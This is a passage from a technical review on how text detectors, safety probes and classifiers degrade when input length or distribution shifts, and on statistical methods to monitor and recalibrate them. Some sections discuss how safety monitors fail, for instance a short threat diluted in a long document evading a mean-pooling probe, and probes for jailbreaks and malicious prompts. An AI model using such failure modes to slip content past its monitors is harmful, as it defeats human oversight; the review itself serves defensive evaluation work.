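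### Detectors of AI-written text at different lengths

Janga and Zhan tested the formula on detectors that need no training. One uses log-likelihood, which measures how predictable a text is to the language model GPT-2. AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. Another detector, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two language models. The human texts came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and the AI texts from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers cut the texts to their first 10 to 200 tokens, which changed the input size but left the evidence share at 100%.

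A threshold set to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens was applied to shorter texts. The last column shows the recall of Binoculars with a separate threshold for each length. All figures are in percent.

| Tokens | False positives predicted by the formula | Binoculars, false positives | Log-likelihood, false positives | Binoculars, recall with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 29.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
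| 20 | 30 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 50 | 21 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 12 | 19.1 | 3.4 | 29.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 59.1 |

Binoculars roughly follows the formula, and its mean score on human text is the same at every length. Its false positive rate at 100 tokens is higher than predicted, perhaps because the mix of texts changed. News made up a third of the human texts at the shorter lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, since few of the news articles were that long.

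The log-likelihood detector's false positive rate, by contrast, fell on shorter texts, because the detector treats less predictable text as more human. The average score of human text dropped from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, probably because a language model has little context for predicting the first words. But the detector was also useless at 10 tokens, where even with a threshold chosen for that length it flagged only 3.7% of the AI texts and 4.8% of the human ones.

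A better threshold can't make up for too little text. In the example with independent tokens, a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80% require

n = ((2.33 + 0.84) / d)²

tokens, where d is the difference between the average token scores of AI and human text. With d = 0.25, this is about 161 tokens, and halving d quadruples it. Applying the same reasoning to the log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens, Janga and Zhan estimate that 80% recall would take about 1,100 tokens, even with 5% false positives. This is an extrapolation, because they tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

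Commercial detectors do much better on short texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts of similar length. The table gives the false positive rates in percent.

| Genre | Average words | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.38 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
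| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.75 |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News | 460 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Novels | 967 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The two shortest genres have most of the highest false positive rates, but length and genre vary together here. On passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews, while GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these passages. There were only 160 human passages of that length, so these rates are based on only a few errors.

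Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same texts they tested on, so the table is somewhat optimistic. Pangram's best thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. This range may exaggerate the drift, because Pangram separated the two classes perfectly on novels, so every threshold in the gap between them worked equally well. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them.

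### Texts written partly by AI

Many texts are written partly by humans and partly by AI, which makes a detector's output ambiguous. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that "98% AI" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the fraction of the text that looks AI-written.

When the task is to detect any AI contribution, a text with one AI-written paragraph has a low evidence share. *Sem-Detect* (2026) varied this share by replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the claims in human peer reviews of 90 papers with claims from AI-written reviews. At low to moderate shares, the detector still tended not to classify the reviews as AI-written. The paper attributes this to features computed over the whole review, which remained mostly human in style.

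AI editing causes a different problem because it can change the style of every sentence while the ideas remain the student's. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) tested four detectors on student essays with different amounts of AI involvement. The detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.94 when the policy allowed only essays written without AI. When it also allowed AI to correct or rewrite a student's draft, recall at a 5% false positive rate dropped for all four, often to nearly zero. The scores of allowed and forbidden essays overlapped too much for any threshold to work. Length is an unlikely cause, since the study had cut the longer student essays to at most 320 words.

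Some detectors have a third label, "mixed", but people disagree about what should count as an error. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave the label "AI" to essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, but that Pangram's false positive rate was much higher if "mixed" also counted as AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of its datasets changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram defines AI editing differently, so the paper doesn't score Pangram on these texts.

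Scoring a text in parts can show where the AI-written material is. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram divides a text into segments and scores each one before classifying the whole text. The version used in that study processed short texts in a single pass and long ones with a sliding window, so good results on short texts don't guarantee good results on long ones.

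Adding up sentence labels can also give an estimate of how much of a document is AI-written. *HACo-Det* (2025) compares ten methods that label each sentence as human or AI. The best, based on the language model DeBERTa, estimated the AI share with an average error of 1.8 percentage points. The other nine were off by 11 to 29 points. The test documents were similar to the training data, and the estimates would probably be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

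### A separate threshold for each length group

If a single threshold gives different error rates at different lengths, one repair is to set a separate threshold for each length group. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score, can do this with a guaranteed false positive rate. It needs m human texts from the length group for calibration. For a new text, the method counts the calibration texts that score at least as high as the new one, adds 1 and divides by m + 1. It flags the text if the result is no higher than the target rate.

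With 99 human-written calibration texts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags a new text only if it scores higher than all 99. If the new text is also human-written and comes from the same source, each of the 100 texts is equally likely to have the highest score. The probability of a false positive is therefore 1 in 100, even if the scores don't follow a normal distribution.

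Guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration texts, a rate of 1% at least 99, and a rate of 0.5% at least 199. Each length group needs its own set. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so with these minimums the actual rate from any one set can still be far from the target. In Janga and Zhan's simulation with a 1% target, the actual rate usually fell between 0.02% and 3.7% with 100 calibration texts, and between 0.5% and 1.8% with 1,000.

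On the real detectors, separate thresholds gave average false positive rates of 4.9% to 5.0% at every length, against a target of 5%. A single threshold for all texts of 10 to 100 tokens was less reliable. With that threshold, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. The false positive rate averaged across the whole group was still close to 5%, and the guarantee covers only that average.

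Separate thresholds can also improve recall. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, found that scores tended to rise with text length, so a single threshold high enough to avoid flagging long human texts missed many short AI texts. They divided 5,000 human calibration texts per dataset into length intervals. On one dataset, with a target false positive rate of 0.5%, the recall of the Binoculars detector was 24% with a single conformal threshold and 73% with a threshold for each interval. On another, recall rose from 74% to 84%.

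The guarantee covers a length group as a whole, not each kind of text within it. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold in Janga and Zhan's test flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of the news texts. Zhu and colleagues also saw higher false positive rates when they calibrated on a single domain, such as BBC news, and tested on others. Unfamiliar writers are another risk: Schnell describes an earlier test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which 89 of 91 English essays by non-native speakers were each flagged by at least one of seven detectors.

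Conformal prediction offers no guarantee for lengths missing from the calibration data. If the longest calibration text has 1,000 tokens, the data doesn't show how human texts of 20,000 tokens score. Using the threshold from the nearest group assumes that scores stay the same at the new length, which was false for both Binoculars and log-likelihood. Janga and Zhan mention calibrating on the texts closest in length to each new text, but this also loses the formal guarantee. The remedy is to collect negatives of the new size. For example, the 812 long harmless prompts in the Gemini probe study would be more than enough to calibrate a 1% false positive rate for prompts of that kind, although checking recall would still require long attacks.

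A detector can also be set to give no verdict on short texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* recommends a minimum length, after finding that the most common length among wrongly flagged human texts was 34 words. Janga and Zhan withhold verdicts for a whole length group if the detector's recall there is too low. Their rule is lenient because it uses the upper end of the confidence interval for recall. When they required 80% recall, none of their detectors gave a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. When they required 50%, only Binoculars did, and only at 200 tokens.

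### Confidence as a warning of failure

Many classifiers report a confidence with each answer. The confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are correct. A drop in confidence on long or short inputs could then indicate errors, but calibration can also depend on input size.

In the earlier example, human token scores average 0 and AI token scores average 0.25. Suppose half of all texts are AI-written, and a text has an average score of 0.233. The probability that AI wrote it is 66% if the text has 25 tokens, 94% if it has 100 and 99.998% if it has 400. A detector that calculates confidence from the average score alone would report the same confidence for all three lengths, so it could be right for at most one.

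Confidence doesn't help detect dilution either. If the mean-pooling probe from the earlier example converts its scores to probabilities with the logistic function, it assigns a 73.1% probability of being harmless to a harmless document and 73.0% to one with a 200-token threat among 100,000 tokens.

Another approach is to train a probe to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes and tested them on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees. They measured how well the probes identified unreliable answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The table shows results for one of the better probes, which reads the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

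| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as in the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same task and a different one | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On long answers, the probe was mediocre even with matching training data and close to chance without it. The probability that the language model assigned to its own answer is a simpler measure that needs no training. It scored 0.57 on short answers, better than the probe in every test where the probe was trained on different data, but −0.01 on long answers.

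These results don't prove that length is the cause. The long answers were summaries of news articles and answers to biomedical questions, while the short ones came from trivia, science and conversational questions. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that length, subject and difficulty change together in their tests. The scores also depend on how the researchers graded the answers. When another language model did the grading, probes trained on different data scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on long answers, which is better but still poor. New probes trained on each kind of data worked fairly well, so the answering model's activations still contained information about correctness, but in a form the old probes couldn't use.

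Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied the confidence of a toxicity classifier for online comments. The classifier was a logistic regression on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each comment. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model. They left the comments and the classifier unchanged, and did not test a change of input size.

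The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance, while its mean confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Someone who monitored only mean confidence might not have realised that the classifier had stopped working. Among answers with 90% confidence, only 56% were correct.

Sahoo and colleagues add noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, for a total shift of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. For an embedding of length 1, this is a rotation of about 31 degrees, rather than the roughly one degree they describe.

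Some of the other results are hard to explain. The AUC also collapsed when the researchers shifted all embeddings in the same direction. Such a shift adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, so it should hardly change how the scores rank, even after the embeddings are rescaled to length 1. The paper also reports that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%. However, it gives an accuracy of 51.7% and reports that confident errors made up 38.4% of all comments, which would put that share at about 80%.

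Confidence can stay high while accuracy falls sharply because a logistic regression's confidence increases with the score's distance from the decision boundary, on either side. Random noise can push a comment's score far across the boundary, and the classifier then assigns the wrong label with as much confidence as it had assigned the right one.

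## Detecting the shift and estimating the loss without labels

The operator of a classifier usually has its inputs and outputs but not the correct labels, so a drop in accuracy can go unnoticed. Input size is the easiest property to monitor, since counting pixels, tokens or nodes takes almost no computation. The check that requires the least computation is to compare a histogram of recent input sizes with one of the sizes in the training data.

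If the longest training text has 1,000 words, a 20,000-word document is outside the training range, and no statistical test is needed. For smaller changes, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the fraction of training texts and of recent texts below each length, and takes the largest difference. If 95% of training texts have fewer than 500 words but only 70% of recent texts do, that difference is at least 0.25. With a large training set and m recent texts, a difference above about 1.36/√m is significant at the 5% level, so about 30 recent texts are enough to detect this change. With 100,000 recent texts, a difference of half a percentage point is also significant, although it would hardly affect accuracy.

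A histogram of input sizes can show that sizes have changed but not whether the classifier makes more errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about monitoring inputs in general, and also distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. For example, the average text might double in length because users have started pasting in whole reports, or because the software no longer removes web page code. Both could produce the same histogram, but the second should be fixed in the software.

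Accuracy can also collapse while the histogram stays the same, as it did for RoBERTa when the long and short reviews swapped classes. And a histogram doesn't show evidence share, which can differ between documents of the same length.

### Comparing features and outputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. To detect a shift, it compares a reference set from the training distribution with a batch of recent inputs.

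1. Convert every input into a short list of numbers, such as the features in the classifier's last layer.
2. Calculate how much the lists in the two sets differ.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a limit, usually 5%.

The second step can run a separate KS test on each number in the list. Ten tests would produce more false alarms than one, so the Bonferroni correction divides the p-value limit by the number of tests. With ten numbers per input, at least one p-value has to be below 0.5% to detect a shift.

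Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers together. It starts from a similarity between two inputs x and x′,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale and is often the median distance between inputs. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k between two old inputs + average k between two new inputs − 2 × average k between an old and a new input.

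If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 among old inputs, 0.8 among new inputs and 0.5 between old and new inputs, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. To get a p-value, the test mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original one.

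Black-box shift detection looks for shift in the classifier's own outputs. Lipton and others developed it for label shift, where the mix of labels changes but the inputs within each class stay the same. If the classifier distinguishes the classes well enough, any such change also changes the mix of outputs.

A size shift can change the outputs too. In the earlier example of a detector that averages token scores, the average for human texts has a standard deviation of 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.05 at 400, while its mean stays at 0. The cumulative distributions at the two lengths differ by at most 0.16, so a KS test on the scores needs about 70 texts to detect the change. A test on the verdicts alone would need about 300, because the only change in them is that the false positive rate drops from 1% to almost zero.

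A classifier's outputs can't reveal changes in parts of the input it never processes. If the software cuts every text at 512 tokens, a threat after that point doesn't affect the outputs. A histogram of the original text lengths would at least show that many texts exceed the limit.

### The 2019 comparison of shift tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They created ten kinds of shift, including added noise, geometric changes and the removal of images from one class. They changed 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. No shift changed the number of pixels. The closest to a size shift combined rotation, translation and zooming in by 10% to 40%, which changes the apparent object size.

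The table gives the percentage of shifts that some of the methods detected at the 5% significance level. The domain classifier is a second classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on inputs it wasn't trained on, the old and new inputs differ.

| Recent images | Classifier outputs, KS tests | Features from an untrained network, MMD | Raw pixels, KS tests | Domain classifier |
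|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| 100 | 47 | 43 | 36 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 61 | 54 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 79 | not tested | 72 | 67 |

Black-box shift detection with KS tests on the output probabilities was the best method overall. Its advantage depended on the test, since MMD on the same outputs detected only 50% of shifts at 1,000 images. At that sample size, the KS version detected 97% of the strongest geometric changes and 70% of the weakest.

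Rabanser and colleagues describe detection rates above 50% as better than chance. That threshold is too strict, because a test at the 5% significance level raises an alarm at most about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. On COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, the reference images covered half of the viewing angles and the new images covered the other half. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The tests even found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

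To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. However, it measures accuracy on the new kind of input, not on the whole batch, which may contain few such inputs.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of the comparison and got similar detection rates. It also gives separate results for adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a classifier. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, KS tests on pixels and on random combinations of pixels detected none of these shifts, and MMD detected 7%. In the 2019 results, which average over both image sets, tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83% of the adversarial shifts. A test can easily miss a harmful change if the features it compares have little to do with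 the classifier's decision.

### How the shifted fraction affects detection

Suppose one feature moves by one standard deviation in every changed input. If a fraction f of the batch has changed, the batch average moves by only f standard deviations. The average of n inputs has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a one-sided 5% test that detects the shift 80% of the time needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / f)² ≈ 6.2 / f²

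inputs. The formula assumes that the old average is known exactly, and it ignores the slightly larger spread of a mixed batch.

| Shifted fraction | Inputs needed | Changed inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 25 | about 12 |
| 10% | 620 | 62 |

The detection rates of the winning method in *Failing Loudly* follow this pattern only partly. They are again in percent.

| Shifted fraction | 20 images | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
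|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 24 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% | 28 | 52 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% | 41 | 61 | 84 | 86 |

When the fraction of shifted images fell from 50% to 10%, the number of images needed to detect the shift just over half the time rose from 50 to 1,000. This 20-fold increase is close to the factor of 25 in the formula. But reducing the fraction from 100% to 50% raised the number needed by much less than the predicted factor of 4. The averages include some shifts that are obvious in a few images and others that are hard to detect even in 10,000, so a single formula can't fit them well.

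A test on the average may also fail to distinguish a large change in a few documents from a small change in all of them. The average moves by the same amount whether a tenth of the documents are completely new or every document is one-tenth new. When each new input is very different from the old ones, looking for individual outliers works better. If 10% of recent texts are longer than anything in the training data, a batch of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one of them.

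Some tests can detect a shift from a small batch when every input has changed. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. On one of these, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They ran eight tests from two software packages on batches of 16, 32 and 64 new images. The Cramér–von Mises test, which is related to KS, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed much larger batches. They calculated these rates only on batches of changed images, so the results don't show how often each test would raise a false alarm.

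### Monitoring a continuous stream

An operator who runs a test at the 5% significance level every day on unchanged data has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). A stricter limit would delay detection of real shifts. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, add that the batch size needed depends on the shift, so it can't be known in advance. Sequential tests avoid both problems by updating the evidence after every input.

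Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on a method that treats monitoring as a series of bets. For each new input, it calculates a conformal p-value, roughly the fraction of calibration inputs with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by

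1 + ε × (p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. No strategy can expect to gain if the data are unchanged. The probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, however long the monitoring continues.

Suppose the score is the length of a text, and every new text is longer than all the calibration texts. The p-values are then close to 0, and a bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by about 1.5 with each text. After 12 texts the wealth exceeds 100, which would happen in at most 1% of unchanged streams. If only a tenth of the texts were that long, the losses on ordinary texts would cancel the gains. With half the stake the wealth would grow, but it would typically take about 360 texts to reach 100.

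A standard test of this kind raises an alarm at any change, including a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues propose a version that first tries to adapt by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. In their example of a model that predicts sepsis, reweighting is enough if the patients become younger and the training data contain many young patients. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, reweighting fails and the monitor raises an alarm. By the same logic, the monitor could adapt to a change in the proportions of familiar text lengths but not to lengths beyond the training range. The main test needs the correct label for each input, but a second test, which helps identify the cause of an alarm, uses only the inputs.

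Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, need no labels. Their monitor can change what it measures as data arrive. Before each input, it chooses a function f from the earlier inputs, such as a measure of how blurry an image is. The return r is the value of f for the new input minus its average over a calibration set, and the evidence M changes according to

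M_new = (1 + M_old) × (1 + λr),

where λ is the size of the bet. If every return were zero, M would rise by 1 with each input and reach 1,000 after 1,000 inputs. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 inputs. Strictly, this guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, but 30 calibration inputs were enough in their experiments. On three real streams of text or images, adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false alarm rate. The guarantee is weaker than in *WATCH*, since an unchanged stream will keep producing occasional false alarms.

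Amoukou and colleagues try to raise an alarm only when a shift increases the classifier's errors. They train a second model to predict how large the classifier's error is on each input. Using labelled data, they choose a threshold for the predicted error so that most inputs above it have large actual errors. The monitor tracks the fraction of inputs whose predicted error exceeds the threshold, and raises an alarm when this fraction is clearly higher than the original rate of large errors plus a tolerance.

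The second model can be quite inaccurate. In tests on four tables of data, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but it still found 40% to 90% of the large ones. Usually no more than a quarter of the inputs it selected were wrongly selected. The false alarm guarantee holds only if inputs with small errors don't exceed the threshold more often than before, and a size shift could easily violate that condition. An error model trained on short texts might rate every long text as risky, even those the classifier handles well, or it might miss the errors on long texts altogether.

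The method also averages over the whole period since deployment, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), so a late shift takes longer to detect. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% on its first 10,000 inputs and 50% afterwards, its average error rate exceeds 10% only after another 1,250 inputs.

### Scores for single inputs

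An out-of-distribution score rates how unusual a single input is, so it can be used to flag one document without a batch. Common choices are low confidence and the distance between the input's features and the centre of the training data. Almansour and Tonguz tested six such scores on the aerial photographs. The scores separated new images from old ones with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.77. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 83% to 88% of the other.

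The same photographs were much easier to detect in batches. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.73 means that their means are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. By the formula for the shifted fraction, about nine images are then enough to detect the shift, although the test is nearly useless on a single image.

Differences in length can make a score look better than it is. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested how well four scores computed from a small language model's activations separated spam from ordinary messages, and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules) from ordinary prompts. Saghir then repeated the comparison with equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts in each length range. The table gives the AUC.

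| Score | Spam, all lengths | Spam, matched lengths | Jailbreaks, all lengths | Jailbreaks, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²HScore | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

The score that did best on spam was close to guessing once the lengths matched, while another improved from 0.528 to 0.805. Matching lengths doesn't prove that length caused the difference, because it also changes which texts remain in the test. For the trajectory radius, only 30% of the spam data remained.

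Saghir also found scores that ranked texts the wrong way round. On length-matched hate speech, the trajectory radius, a distance from the centre of the normal texts, had an AUC of 0.444, although a classifier trained on the same features reached 0.644. The hateful texts had a more distant centre but were less spread out. The average squared distance of a group is

(distance of the group's centre)² + spread around that centre,

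so a compact group can be closer on average than the normal texts are, even if its centre has moved.

Longer inputs can become compact in this way. If a feature is an average over tokens, going from 100 to 400 tokens halves its standard deviation. Its average squared distance from the training mean, in units of the variance at 100 tokens, drops from 1 to 0.25. The mean would have to move by about 0.87 training standard deviations before the longer texts looked more unusual than the training texts. A score based on this distance could rate texts of an unfamiliar length as more typical than the training texts themselves.

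Averaging can also hide a small unfamiliar part of an input, just as mean pooling hides a small piece of evidence. *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) derives this effect, rather than measuring it, for images with small defects. The paper attributes it to higher resolution, but enlarging a photograph also enlarges the defect; the dilution occurs when the picture includes more of the surroundings. Kramár and colleagues measured the same effect in their mean-pooling probe.

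The maximum has the same trade-off as in pooling, and papers differ on whether to use it. *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022) uses it to catch small defects, while *Unsupervised Learning of Multi-level Structures for Anomaly Detection* (2021) uses the average instead to avoid false alarms on slightly corrupted images. *Rainproof* (2022), which scores generated text, averages over the sequence and reports no interesting results from the minimum or maximum. These choices are compatible if the unfamiliar parts were small in the first case and spread over much of the input in the other two.

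Taking the maximum of the final scores may also be too late, because many image classifiers average each feature over all positions before computing any score, which discards the feature's peaks and spread (*DAVIS*, 2026). *LACToS* (Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods for directly finding small unusual regions excel at detecting industrial defects but can do much worse elsewhere, especially when normal images are of several different kinds.

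### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Importance weighting estimates accuracy on new data from labelled old data. It gives each old example the weight q(x)/p(x), which is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before. Suppose 80% of the labelled texts are short and 20% are medium-length, and the classifier is right on 95% and 70% of them respectively. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If recent texts are 40% short and 60% medium, the weights are 0.5 and 3, and the estimate is

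0.8 × 0.5 × 95% + 0.2 × 3 × 70% = 80%.

This works if texts of the same length are as difficult to classify as before. For lengths absent from the labelled data, p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. The estimate can also be unreliable when a length is rare in the labelled data. If only one of 1,000 labelled texts is long but half of the recent ones are, that text has a weight of 500, and the estimate changes by 50 points depending on whether the classifier got it right.

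Other methods use the classifier's confidence. The simplest takes the average confidence on the new inputs as the estimated accuracy. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), this tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift, because classifiers often stay confident when they are wrong.

Average thresholded confidence corrects for part of this. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of the labelled old inputs, the method picks the confidence value that 10% of those inputs fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of the new inputs fall below 0.7, the method estimates an error rate of 25%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies a similar threshold to a score that combines the predictions of two models.

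Thresholding can make the estimate much more accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several methods on heart images with artificial shifts, using test sets that contain only the two rarest classes. The unadjusted estimate from the highest class probability was off by 15.1 percentage points on average, and the thresholded version by 3.2. With energy as the confidence score, the errors were 62.3 and 18.8 points.

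No confidence-based method can detect an error that leaves the confidence unchanged. In the dilution example, the mean-pooling probe labels every 100,000-token document harmless with almost the same confidence, whether or not it contains a threat. The probe's accuracy is 50% if half of the documents contain a threat and 99% if 1% do. Neither the average confidence nor a confidence threshold can distinguish the two cases. The radar paper states more generally that unlabelled data and a model's outputs usually don't determine its accuracy without further assumptions.

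A third approach relies on a linear relation between accuracy on old and new data. A straight line fitted to the results of several models scored on both can then predict another model's new accuracy from its old accuracy. Almansour and Tonguz's three models roughly follow such a line on one of the new collections. Their accuracies were 97.5%, 97.7% and 97.9% on the old photographs, and 88.2%, 91.0% and 93.3% on the new ones. But there are only three models, and differences of 0.2 percentage points on the old photographs could be due to chance.

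Fitting the line also requires labelled data with the same shift, so the line can't replace the first labelled test at a new size. Its estimates can be badly wrong when models handle size differently. For example, Øhrstrøm and colleagues' vision transformers were almost equally accurate at the training size but differed widely in accuracy on larger images.

### Labelled tests on a grid of sizes

Because none of these estimates is reliable beyond the training range, the safest way to measure the loss is to build labelled inputs of the new sizes. Leest and colleagues similarly recommend, for shifts in general, reproducing the observed change on data with known labels. For a harmful-text classifier, this can mean placing labelled 200-word passages in harmless text. The table shows the evidence share at four lengths under each of two rules for adding passages.

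| Length in words | One passage | One passage per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 16,000 | 1.25% | 20% |
| 64,000 | 0.3% | 20% |

Going down the last column changes the length but not the evidence share, while going across a row changes only the share. Using different passages, rather than copies of one, avoids the unnatural repetition in LongGuard's control. A second grid with another kind of filler could help test familiarity. The passages should also appear at varying positions.

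With 100 harmful documents in each cell, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Measuring a low false positive rate takes more data. Even if the classifier flags none of 300 harmless documents, its actual false positive rate could be about 1%. Using the same passages in every cell of the grid makes the cells easier to compare, because their difficulty stays the same.

The passages should come from sources that the classifier was not trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Ordinary cross-validation splits the combined data at random, so the training data includes prompts from the same dataset as every test prompt. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with training on all datasets except one and testing on the one left out. The table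 gives the AUC for probes on four language models.

| Language model | Random splits | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Random splits inflated the Llama probe's AUC by 8.4 points. They also didn't predict which probes would generalize, since the Llama probe had the lowest AUC on random splits but did much better than either Qwen probe on held-out datasets. Results for individual datasets varied even more. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on it, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

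When data is split at random, a probe can score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations with 89% accuracy. Typical length may be one of the clues, but Fomin didn't test it separately. The gap also appeared in datasets that contained both classes, and removing 14 features that seemed specific to certain datasets hardly changed the AUC, so the exact cause is unclear.

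Part of the 8.4 points may come from how Fomin calculated the held-out AUC, which pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

The same procedure can hold out a range of sizes instead of a dataset. A developer whose labelled texts run up to 4,000 words could train on those below 1,000 words and test on the rest. This test is less controlled than a constructed grid because the longer texts may also differ in subject. But the texts are real, and the developer already has the labels.

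## Training, chunking and adaptation methods that reduce the loss

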